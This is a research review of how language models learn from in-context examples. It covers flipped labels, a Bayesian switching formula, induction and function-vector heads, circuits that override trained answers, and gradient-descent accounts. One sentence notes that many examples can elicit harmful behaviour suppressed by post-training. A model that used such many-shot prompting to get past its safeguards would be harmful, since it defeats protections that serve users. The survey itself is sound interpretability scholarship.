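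The models had started far below chance, and the improvement brought them on average only to about chance. Symbol tuning therefore removed much of the resistance without making the models reliable at the new rule. It also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts with instructions and meaningful labels by 6.3 points. Because symbol tuning changes the weights, a user can't apply it in the middle of a conversation.

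#### A zero that follows from its definition

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, draws the much stronger conclusion that a few examples cannot make small models change the meaning of a label. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero throughout.

The override rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly, so the zero is not evidence of how the models behave. An answer counts towards the rate only if it matches both the true label and the label that the flipped examples require, and these two labels always differ. If a review is favourable, for example, the true label is "positive" and the required one is "negative".

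The study's other measurements are more informative. The table shows how often five of the models gave the label the examples required on a set of film reviews. These rates are calculated from the models' accuracy, since with only two labels, every answer that isn't the true label is the required one.

| Answers that follow the flipped labels (%) | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
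|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 22 | 17 | 34 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after post-training | 13 | 24 | 31 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 22 | 35 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 15 | 27 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

Some of these answers are ordinary mistakes, since the pretrained Llama model still got 8 per cent of the reviews wrong with eight correct examples. But mistakes can't explain why it followed the flipped labels 63 per cent of the time. Most of the models' answers were still changing when the experiment stopped at eight examples, so the results don't show how often the models would follow flipped labels if given more. On four of the five tasks with two labels, the pretrained version of Llama followed the flipped labels more often than the post-trained version, which agrees with the results for PaLM.

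The prompts also made the switch harder than necessary. Each began with an instruction to classify the text as "POS" or "NEG", with no hint that the labels had an unusual meaning, so the examples had to outweigh that instruction as well as the prior. In a real correction, the user's instruction supports the new pattern.

In a task with four news topics, the examples labelled each topic as the next one on a list. The post-trained Llama model gave the true topic 44 per cent of the time, the required topic 21 per cent, and one of the other two topics 35 per cent. The examples had weakened the old pattern without establishing the new one, which doesn't fit a simple choice between the true topic and the required one.

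Other studies of small models differ on how hard the task is. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with about 1.3 billion parameters could learn flipped labels from examples. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model that had to swap "yes" and "no" in its answers did very badly with examples alone, and much better after fine-tuning. The choice of task seems to matter a good deal. Lu and colleagues found that models of every size began to follow the flipped labels on one dataset, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

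### Predicting when the switch comes

Once models could read long prompts, researchers began to give them dozens or hundreds of examples, an approach that Agarwal and colleagues studied in 2024. In the same year, Anil and colleagues showed that enough examples can bring out harmful behaviour that post-training had suppressed. In both cases the prior opposes the examples, so the Bayesian account should predict how many examples it takes to overcome the prior.

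Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula with four adjustable numbers. It also covers *activation steering*, a technique in which researchers add a vector to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. For N examples and a steering strength of m,

log-odds of the new behaviour = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

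probability of the new behaviour = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The number b stands for the prior and is negative when the prior opposes the new behaviour. The weight of the examples is γ, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. When α is zero, every example counts equally, as in the calculation with dates. As α rises towards one, each further example adds less.

The new behaviour becomes more likely than the old one when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

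N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the date example there is no steering, and with natural logarithms b is −6.9 and γ is 1.1. If α is zero, N* is 6.3, so the switch comes with the seventh example. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows only with the square root of the number of examples, so the switch doesn't come until the fortieth. It is also much more gradual, with the probability of the new pattern reaching 7.5 per cent after 16 examples instead of four, and 87 per cent after 64 instead of eight. If a user keeps adding similar examples, each one may therefore help less than the last.

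Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a certain statement, such as one typical of a psychopath or a moral nihilist. The prompt included up to 128 earlier exchanges as examples, in which the assistant had answered in character. For each set, the probability of an answer in character changed little at first as examples were added, then rose quickly and levelled off. Positive steering moved the whole curve towards fewer examples, and negative steering moved it towards more.

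To check the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to the results for some steering strengths and used it to predict the results for others. The predictions correlated strongly with the model's behaviour (r = 0.98 on average), as did the predicted switching points with the observed ones (r = 0.97). The team found similar patterns on a flipped-label task from Agarwal and colleagues, in which the model classified financial news under three scrambled labels.

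These correlations are less impressive than they look. The formula was tested on new steering strengths, but it had been fitted to results covering the same range of example counts. Using results from the first ten examples to correctly predict behaviour after 100 would have been stronger evidence. Bigelow and colleagues also chose behaviours that they expected the model to learn almost perfectly within 128 examples, so their main tests left out cases in which a model never switches. And many processes produce S-shaped curves without involving anything like Bayes' rule.

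A more specific prediction is that the effects of steering and examples add up on the log-odds scale. They did so over a moderate range of steering strengths, which would be a surprising coincidence if the two had nothing in common. With stronger steering the effects no longer added up, and in another small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The formula describes averages over many prompts, so it cannot predict at which message a particular conversation will switch. The examples it covers also differ from most corrections, in which the user states a rule in words and may give no examples. Bigelow and colleagues didn't measure how many examples would have the same effect as a stated rule.

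### Recognising a task or learning a new one

Xie and colleagues' theory is about *task recognition*, because it requires the concept to be in the training data already. It doesn't cover *task learning*, in which examples teach a model a relationship it didn't know.

A 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues seemed to show that examples only help models recognize tasks they already learned in training. They replaced the labels in their examples with random ones and found that the models' accuracy fell only slightly. They concluded that the examples helped by showing what the texts looked like, which labels were available and how to format an answer, but did not teach the models how the texts related to the labels.

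This result is compatible with the Bayesian account. The texts and format of the examples are evidence as well as the labels, and random labels support the correct meaning of "positive" about as often as the opposite one, so the model still relies on its prior to choose between them. But random labels also suggest that the labels are unreliable, so a Bayesian model should become less certain, even if its top answer stays the same.

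Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, looked for this effect by measuring the probability models gave each label. With random labels in the prompt, the largest model they tested, Llama 2 70B, gave the correct answer a lower probability on all nine tasks, with a reduction of about 40 per cent on film reviews. Other models showed the same effect on nearly every task they could do in the first place. The Falcon models also became less certain on film reviews.

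Kossen and colleagues found that random labels do more harm as the number of examples grows, and that larger models react to them more strongly. Min and colleagues were likely to miss this because they measured only accuracy, always used 16 examples, and tested just one model with more than 20 billion parameters. Kossen and colleagues add that some of the models in the earlier study may have been close to guessing anyway, so random labels could not have lowered their accuracy much.

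Kossen and colleagues then took private messages between two of the authors and asked models to tell who had written each one. All the Llama 2 models did better than chance and improved with more examples. This looks like task learning, because the task could not have been in any training data, and the models could not have learned there how these two people write.

A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that the models already had a more general concept, such as "each label belongs to one writer's style", and used the examples to fill in the details. Likewise, a model could follow a naming scheme that a user has just invented if the scheme combines familiar parts. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because almost any success can count as recognition if the concept is general enough. Xie and colleagues' small models, trained on only five concepts, failed on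 new ones, but that doesn't show how far a model trained on much of the web can generalise.

Kossen and colleagues got a different result with flipped labels. As they added examples, performance under the flipped rule improved and then reached a plateau. Additional prompting helped, but they found no prompt that made the models follow the rule completely. This is a problem for the simplest version of the account, in which enough consistent examples should make the flipped rule nearly certain if the model gives it any probability at all. Bigelow and colleagues observed near-perfect switches, but they used a newer model and mostly tasks they expected it to learn, so their results don't settle the matter.

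### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

A Bayesian learner's estimates should not change, on average, when it adds data it generated itself. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin and estimates the chance of heads on the next one. It could also generate the next 25 tosses itself before making the estimate. Over many repetitions, its average estimate should be the same as before, because the generated tosses contain no new information about the coin. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*.

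*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 have this property. After seeing 50 real coin tosses and inventing 25 more, most models passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. When the models invented 100 tosses, more of them drifted away from their original estimates. They did worse on numbers drawn from a bell curve, where every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in words, about patients with and without a symptom and a disease.

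Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results rule out the claim that these models follow Bayes' rule exactly. The models may still roughly approximate it, especially over short stretches of text, because small errors add up as a model generates more. This makes the Bayesian account less useful for explaining long conversations, where much of the context is the model's own replies. The largest version of GPT-3 did better in the coin experiments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason.

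Another difficulty is that the log-odds formula gives independent examples the same total in any order. But when Xie and colleagues reordered the same four examples in their artificial task, accuracy changed by 10 to 40 per cent. Kossen and colleagues found that when the rule changed partway through a prompt, models relied more on the examples nearest the end.

Giving more weight to recent text is a mistake for coin tosses, but it makes sense in a conversation, where users change their minds and a later instruction usually replaces an earlier one. A Bayesian model that had learned this from its training data would also favour recent messages. The order effects are therefore stronger evidence against the simple formula, which assumes that the rule never changes, than against the general idea that models treat context as evidence.

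Examples can also fail to change how often a model uses each of several options. Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, asked two models with 7 billion parameters to generate rows of data that resembled real tables, and put up to 100 real rows in the prompt. They then compared the frequency of each value in the generated and the real data:

distance = ½ Σ |real frequency − generated frequency|

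The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two tables have no values in common. For the month column in a table of bank customers, the distance after 100 examples was still 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.58 for Mistral 7B. Simply copying the frequencies in 100 random rows would have given a distance of about 0.12 to 0.14 on columns of this kind. The examples therefore contained much more information than the models used. In a table of card payments, 0.58 per cent of the real transactions were fraudulent, and the prompt stated this rate. Neither model produced any fraudulent transactions in any sample of 10,000 rows, where about 58 would be expected.

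Pelusi and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the models remain tied to the frequencies they learned in pretraining, and call this "lock-in". The term is somewhat too strong, because in all three tables the average distance for such columns fell as the number of examples rose. For columns with nine values or fewer, it ended at 0.16 or less. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on a tenth of each table reduced the average distance to between 0.03 and 0.07, but used between 1,116 and 129,668 rows instead of 100. The prompts may also have contributed to the gap, since they gave summary statistics for numeric columns but no frequencies for most of the others.

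Matching a frequency is a different task from following a rule. A model told to put the day first in dates can do so every time. To match a frequency, it has to vary its choices in the right proportions, even though it can't see the other rows it has generated from the same prompt. Some style corrections also ask for a frequency. A user might want em dashes at the rate of the human essays in Freeburg's sample, about three per 1,000 words. That is a harder target than a complete ban, and a few pages of sample text may not be enough to convey it.

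## The attention circuits that carry a new rule

Bayes' rule can describe how a model weighs examples against its training prior, but it doesn't identify which parts of the network do the weighing. Researchers look for these parts by interfering with the model's computation. In an *ablation*, for instance, they switch off an attention head and check what the model can no longer do. A *circuit* is a group of connected components that together produce some behaviour. The simplest circuit copies a token from earlier in the context, and a more elaborate one changes the answer to a sum.

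### Copying the token that came next

If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, a language model usually expects B to follow:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers work together. For example, a travel itinerary might mention "Hotel Quillon", a name the model has never seen, and later repeat the word "Hotel".

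1. At "Quillon", a *previous-token head* in a lower layer attends to the token just before it. The vector at "Quillon" now also contains the information that "Hotel" came before.
2. At the second "Hotel", an *induction head* in a higher layer attends to earlier positions that came after "Hotel", which leads it to "Quillon".
3. The induction head copies "Quillon" to the current position and so raises its probability as the next token.

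The induction head depends on the previous-token head because nothing in "Quillon" itself links it to "Hotel". The induction head must therefore be in a later layer than the previous-token head, so a model with a single layer can't form this circuit. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice. The model can't have memorised the sequence, so any success in repeating it must come from the context.

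They also followed 34 models through training. Induction heads appeared early and suddenly, just as the models became much better at using context. The team measured this ability by comparing how well the models predicted the 500th token in a text with how well they predicted the 50th. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced the advantage at the 500th token. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

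Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) reach a compatible result with a different method in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They replaced every attention head in three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with its average behaviour across a large body of text. Early in training, this made the models no worse at predicting real text. It began to hurt their predictions around the time induction appeared, so until then attention had contributed little that was specific to the text being processed.

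Literal copying is little help to a user who wants dates in a different order. If the context contains "You arrive on 4 March", an induction head can help to produce "4" the next time "You arrive on" appears, but the next date may be 9 March. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads can also match and complete patterns that are similar but not identical. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces a circuit of this kind in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters as they sorted sentences into classes with arbitrary labels. In the middle layers, heads add the class of each example to the vector at its label. In the upper layers, other heads match the class of the new sentence to these stored classes and copy the corresponding label. The circuit resembles induction but matches classes of sentences instead of tokens.

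### Vectors that carry a task

The heads sometimes carry a description of the task instead of a particular answer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found this with simple tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, the capital of a country or the plural of a noun.

They gave a model prompts with examples of one task and recorded the average output of each attention head at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and ran the model again. During this run, they replaced the output of a single head with its average from the intact prompts:

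effect of a head = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

A head with a large effect carries information about the task that the shuffled examples lack. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues selected the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs on a task is that task's *function vector*. When the team added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, the model often did the task without any examples.

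| Average accuracy on six tasks (%) | Without the function vector | With the function vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary prose. When a sentence introduced a word and continued with "means", GPT-J completed it with the word's opposite 1.5 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2 per cent of the time with it. Adding a function vector in the late layers had much less effect, so the vector seems to start a computation in the layers above it rather than contain the answer itself.

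Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took a vector from a middle layer while a model read examples followed by a dummy question. They inserted it into a second run with a new question and no examples. Across 18 tasks with one-token answers, the models kept 80 to 90 per cent of their normal accuracy, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without the vector.

The same team also tested a vector that conflicted with the examples. They gave a model examples of verbs changed to the past tense, and inserted a vector from a task that changed verbs to their "-ing" forms. The model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. From the middle layers on, it evidently relied on the vector and made little use of the examples, though they were still in the context.

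*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that models remain sensitive to the task throughout a text but build such a transferable vector only when it is needed, which suggests that they don't form it once and keep it. The paper's methods could detect only vectors at a single token and layer, so a more spread-out representation might persist. Still, the result fits with a date rule having to take effect again at each date.

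### Which heads matter more in larger models

Induction heads and function-vector heads could both explain how models learn from examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both functions, and in seven of the models no head ranked in the top 2 per cent for both. But heads that scored highly on one function tended to score fairly highly on the other, so removing induction heads may also remove some of the model's capacity for function vectors.

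Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing the strongest induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference grew with model size.

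The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on tasks with examples but selected induction heads for their behaviour on random tokens. They reduced this advantage by using different tasks for selection and testing. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how well models predict late tokens in ordinary text. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger.

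The importance of induction heads also depends on the task and the model's architecture. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial sequences of tokens, a task suited to copying. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while one with 3 billion stayed somewhat above it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that models that gain layers during training, or run the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads than a standard model does. Even in these models, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with examples more than removing induction heads did.

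The two types of head may also share an origin. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that copying, the easier function, helps a model develop the more abstract one.

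### Sums that are one too high

Giving the capital of a country doesn't contradict anything a model learned in training, so these tasks show how a model identifies a rule but not how it overrides a habit. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a task that does require this. The prompt contains sums whose answers are all one too high:

1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=

Suppose a prompt gives examples that add one to every sum, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asks for 3+3. A model that follows arithmetic answers 6, and a model that follows the examples answers 7. Ye and colleagues gave six open models up to 32 such examples, with numbers up to 999. All six learned the rule to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after eight examples. The answer that fit the new rule never appeared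 among the examples, so the models couldn't have copied it.

#### Path patching

Ye and colleagues used *path patching* to find the components responsible. They ran Google's Gemma-2 9B on the prompt above and on an ordinary version, "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=", and recorded its activations. Then they reran the false sums, replacing one head's output with its output from the ordinary run. They let this replacement reach only one destination, such as the final scores or another head. If the model's answer moves from 7 back towards 6, that head helps to add the extra 1 through that path.

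Let D be the score of 6 minus the score of 7. The team measured the effect of a replacement as

effect = (D after patching − D with false sums) / (D with false sums − D with ordinary sums)

An effect of zero means the replacement changed nothing, and −100 per cent means it restored the ordinary preference for 6. Suppose D is −2 with the false sums and 8 with the ordinary ones. If replacing one head raises D from −2 to 0.7, the effect is 2.7 / −10, or −27 per cent. Ye and colleagues measured an effect of that size for head 7 in layer 39. They worked backwards from the final scores to the heads that influence them directly, then to the heads that feed into those.

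#### From the examples to the new answer

The heads they found suggest the following sequence:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the early layers draft the ordinary answer, 2.
2. The next token is "3". At this position, *previous-token heads* attend back to the "=", where the model had expected 2, and register the mismatch. The same happens at the answer to "2+2=".
3. At the final "=", the early layers draft 6. *Function induction heads* in later layers attend to the answers of the examples, retrieve the mismatch and add "+1" to the residual stream.
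4. *Consolidation heads* in the last two layers combine this information with the draft, and the model answers 7.

The circuit has the same structure as ordinary induction, but carries a change instead of a token:

| | Ordinary induction | Function induction |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the context | "Hotel" followed by "Quillon" | "1+1=" followed by "3" |
| What previous-token heads add at the second item | "Hotel" came before | The expected answer was 2 |
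| What the later heads bring to the new position | "Quillon" | "+1" |

Path patching shows which heads affect the answer and how they are connected, and the heads' attention patterns show where they get their information. The claims that the previous-token heads register a mismatch and that the consolidation heads combine information from several sources are interpretations of this evidence, so they are less firmly supported.

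Ye and colleagues tested the "+1" step more directly. They added the outputs of function induction heads to a prompt that contained no sums, "2=2, 3=", which the model would normally complete with 3. Each head contributed a different part of the rule. One raised the score of 4, another raised the scores of all digits above 3, and others lowered the scores of 3 and 2. Together, nine heads shifted the answer up by one across the range of input digits.

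Ye and colleagues found the same three groups of heads in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as in Gemma, although the consolidation heads in Mistral gave weaker signals. In Llama 2, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while all the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues had identified are below layer 20. A late position makes sense for the function induction heads because the model has to compute a sum before it can add one to it.

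#### Replacing six heads

With sixteen examples, Gemma-2 9B followed the new rule 86 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the outputs those heads produced on the ordinary prompt. After that, the model gave the ordinary sum 100 per cent of the time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

All sixteen false sums were still in the prompt, yet the model answered as it would have if they had been correct. The most natural explanation is that the early layers compute the ordinary sum whatever the examples show, and a few late heads then alter it. The model therefore still computes its trained answer when it follows a new rule of this kind. If the same is true of corrections in conversation, a model could revert to its trained answer whenever the signal from the late heads becomes too weak, without relearning anything.

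The experiment doesn't fully establish this. Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a run in which every sum was correct, rather than silencing the heads, and the replacement outputs may themselves have favoured the ordinary answer. The circuit is also incomplete by the standard tests the team applied.

The same six heads contribute to other tasks. When Ye and colleagues replaced them, Gemma also became much less accurate at giving sums that were two too high, answering multiple-choice questions whose answers had all moved down by one letter, and using a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet. Gemma kept some accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and the cipher, so other components must help with these.

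Addition in base 8 shows a limit of the mechanism. In base 8, a column carries over at eight instead of ten, so 25+16 is 43, not 41. But 60+16 is 76 in both systems because nothing carries over. A model that starts from the ordinary sum therefore has to learn when to adjust it as well as how. After 32 examples, Gemma correctly kept the ordinary answer for 93 per cent of the sums without a carry. It made the correct change in only 14 per cent of the sums where just the last digit needed adjusting, and in 16 per cent of those where both digits did. It could learn a constant shift from examples but mostly failed to learn the condition for adjusting the sum. A convention with an exception, such as "put the day first, except in file names", also has a condition, although a user can state it outright.

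### Heads that copy false labels

More direct evidence that models draft the trained answer comes from reading their predictions partway through the network. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) does this with the *logit lens*, which takes the vector at an earlier layer and converts it into scores the way the model normally converts its final vector. The study covered 11 models and 14 datasets, using examples with either correct or consistently wrong labels.

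In the early layers, accuracy was similar for both kinds of example. At a certain "critical layer", between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J, the two began to diverge. Accuracy went on rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues then removed parts of GPT-J above layer 16:

| GPT-J's accuracy (%) | Wrong labels in the examples | Correct labels in the examples |
|---|---|---|
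| Full model | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| Without the late layers | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| Without the late attention heads | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| Without the late feed-forward layers | 38.0 | 65.8 |

Nearly all the benefit of removing the late layers comes from removing their attention heads. But the gap between correct and wrong labels shrinks only from 28 points to 16, so more than half of it is already there by layer 16, and the trained answer is already weakened before the late layers. The benefit was much smaller in two other models, at about 3 points for GPT-2 XL and 1 point for GPT-NeoX.

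Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to *false induction heads*, which attend to the labels of earlier examples of the same class and copy them. In a toy dataset where vegetables were labelled "sport", such a head attended to "sport" when the model reached "beet". The team used this dataset to choose five heads to remove from GPT-J, about 1 per cent of the total. Across the 14 real datasets, removing them reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9 per cent, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct.

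Another test used "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative" as labels for film reviews, and again swapped the labels. The intermediate layers no longer did better than chance. This makes sense if the draft comes from training, because training doesn't link either letter to a favourable review.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports the same order of events in Pythia and Llama models: the middle layers build up the correct answer, and the upper layers override it. It argues that a Bayesian learner would never compute the right answer and then discard it. This objection applies only to theories about the steps inside the network. The account in the previous section concerns the final probabilities, which a network can reach by first computing an answer from its prior and then adjusting it for the context.

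Halawi and colleagues call these heads "false" because they were studying how models come to repeat errors. The same heads would be useful to a user who actually wanted new names for the categories. Ye and colleagues point out that removing such heads to make a model more truthful could also damage its ability to follow unusual rules. Separate research covers how heads resolve conflicts between the context and a remembered fact.

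Some attention heads that respond to the examples suppress the answer those examples support. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave small Pythia models pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule. Among the heads sensitive to the labels, "writers" supported the answer that the rule required and "cancellers" suppressed it. Silencing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent on a task where guessing gives about 50, so that model had barely learned the rule. Cancellers don't generally preserve trained habits, since one group of them supported correct answers when the task was to find antonyms.

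### From examples to a spoken correction

In all these experiments, the model inferred the rule from examples instead of reading it in an instruction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the two by extracting function vectors from examples and from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". With no other prompt, the instruction vectors raised accuracy in the best models from below 20 per cent to above 50.

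But the two kinds of vector came mostly from different heads. Of the 20 most important heads for each, only 4 were the same in Llama 3.1 8B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. Chance would produce fewer than one shared head, so the mechanisms overlap, but a circuit traced with examples may be only a small part of what carries a stated rule. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which fits the common advice to give a model both an instruction and examples. Some of this benefit may come from the stronger intervention, since adding the same vector twice sometimes worked as well.

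The tasks Davidson and colleagues used didn't go against the models' habits, and the prompts Ye and colleagues used didn't include an explicit correction. Neither experiment therefore traces what happens when a user tells a model to abandon a default behavior.

Another reason for caution is that Ye and colleagues traced the circuit only in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle conflicts with their training differently. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. In a model with 32 billion parameters, examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 15.1 points on pictures that contradicted the model's training and lowered it by 1.6 points on ordinary ones. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gains were smaller and less specific to pictures that contradicted their training.

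### Information that a model forms but doesn't use

A model can also extract a pattern from the context and then fail to apply it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words at random to the points of a line or a square grid. They then showed four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, a long list of words produced by moving between neighbouring points. As the list grew, the models' internal vectors for words at neighbouring points became more similar, reflecting the hidden layout.

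The model reliably chose a word from a neighbouring point when the list was in its own reply and it had to continue it. It did much worse when the same list was in the user's message and it had to give the next word in its reply. The internal vectors reflected the layout equally well in both cases. Lepori and colleagues call such information *inert*, meaning that researchers can detect it in the model but the model doesn't use it for the task. The model also has to carry a correction from the user's message into its reply, but a correction usually states the rule, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a long list.

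In a harder test, the list came with examples of a rule, such as "go two points down the grid". The models had to apply the rule to a new word, which required them to use the layout. Their best accuracy was around 40 per cent, on the smaller grid. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 per cent. The models could therefore often learn the rule from examples but had trouble using a layout that the prompt did not describe. This is a reason for users to state a convention explicitly rather than leave the model to infer it from a series of corrected passages.

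Reasoning models did better only on the simpler layouts. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions had some success with words on a line but failed almost completely on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, both Gemini models solved the grid tasks almost perfectly. Written reasoning could help by turning an implicit pattern into text that the model can read. When Lepori and colleagues removed the reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did worse, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did substantially better.

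## Whether reading the context acts like a temporary change of weights

A model can pick up a new rule through fine-tuning, which changes its weights, or by reading the rule in its context, which doesn't. Because the resulting behaviour can look the same, some researchers have proposed that reading the context is equivalent to a short, temporary round of training. One version of this proposal is a hypothesis about the algorithm a model runs as it reads. The other is a mathematical identity that holds for any transformer, whatever it has learned.

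### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Developers train networks by *gradient descent*: they measure the error on some examples and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can produce the result of one such step while its own weights stay fixed. They used linear regression, where the examples are pairs of x and y and the task is to find a W that makes Wx close to y. With N examples and a step size of η, one step changes W by

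ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after this step is

prediction = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Attention can compute this sum directly. It compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier answers, weighting each by how closely its input matches. Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input is 3, and η is 0.4. Gradient descent moves W from 0 to 2 and predicts 6. The attention layer multiplies 3 by each earlier input to get the weights 3 and 6, applies them to the answers 2 and 4, and adds the results to get 30. Multiplying by η/N, which is 0.2, also gives 6.

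The construction needs *linear* attention, which leaves out the softmax that normally turns a head's scores into positive weights that sum to one. When von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers of linear attention on regression problems, the layers learned weights equivalent to those in the construction. Deeper stacks did better than plain gradient descent.

Algorithms other than gradient descent also fit how transformers learn in context. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that transformers can also carry out ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. They trained a 16-layer transformer on noise-free problems and found its predictions much closer to the exact least-squares solution than to a single step of gradient descent. The best-matching algorithm changed with the model's depth and the noise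 in the data, and the largest models approached the Bayesian prediction. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a different method that also uses the curvature of the error. The gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts can therefore both be true, since a model could reach roughly Bayesian predictions by running an algorithm of this kind.

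### Models trained on text

These transformers were trained only on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the results show what a transformer can do with suitable weights, but give little evidence about the weights a model learns by predicting text. For instance, in a model the size of LLaMA 7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in two of the attention matrices to be zero, while the real matrices are far less sparse.

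Another difficulty is that language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt, whereas gradient descent on a batch of examples averages their errors, so their order makes no difference. Some variants of gradient descent process examples one at a time and do depend on order, but Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B was considerably more sensitive to order than these variants.

They also compared the two kinds of learning directly by putting up to eight examples in LLaMA's prompt or fine-tuning the model on the same examples. Learning from the prompt usually gave higher accuracy. The ten most likely next tokens also differed more between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. On a set of news articles, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42 per cent accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69 per cent.

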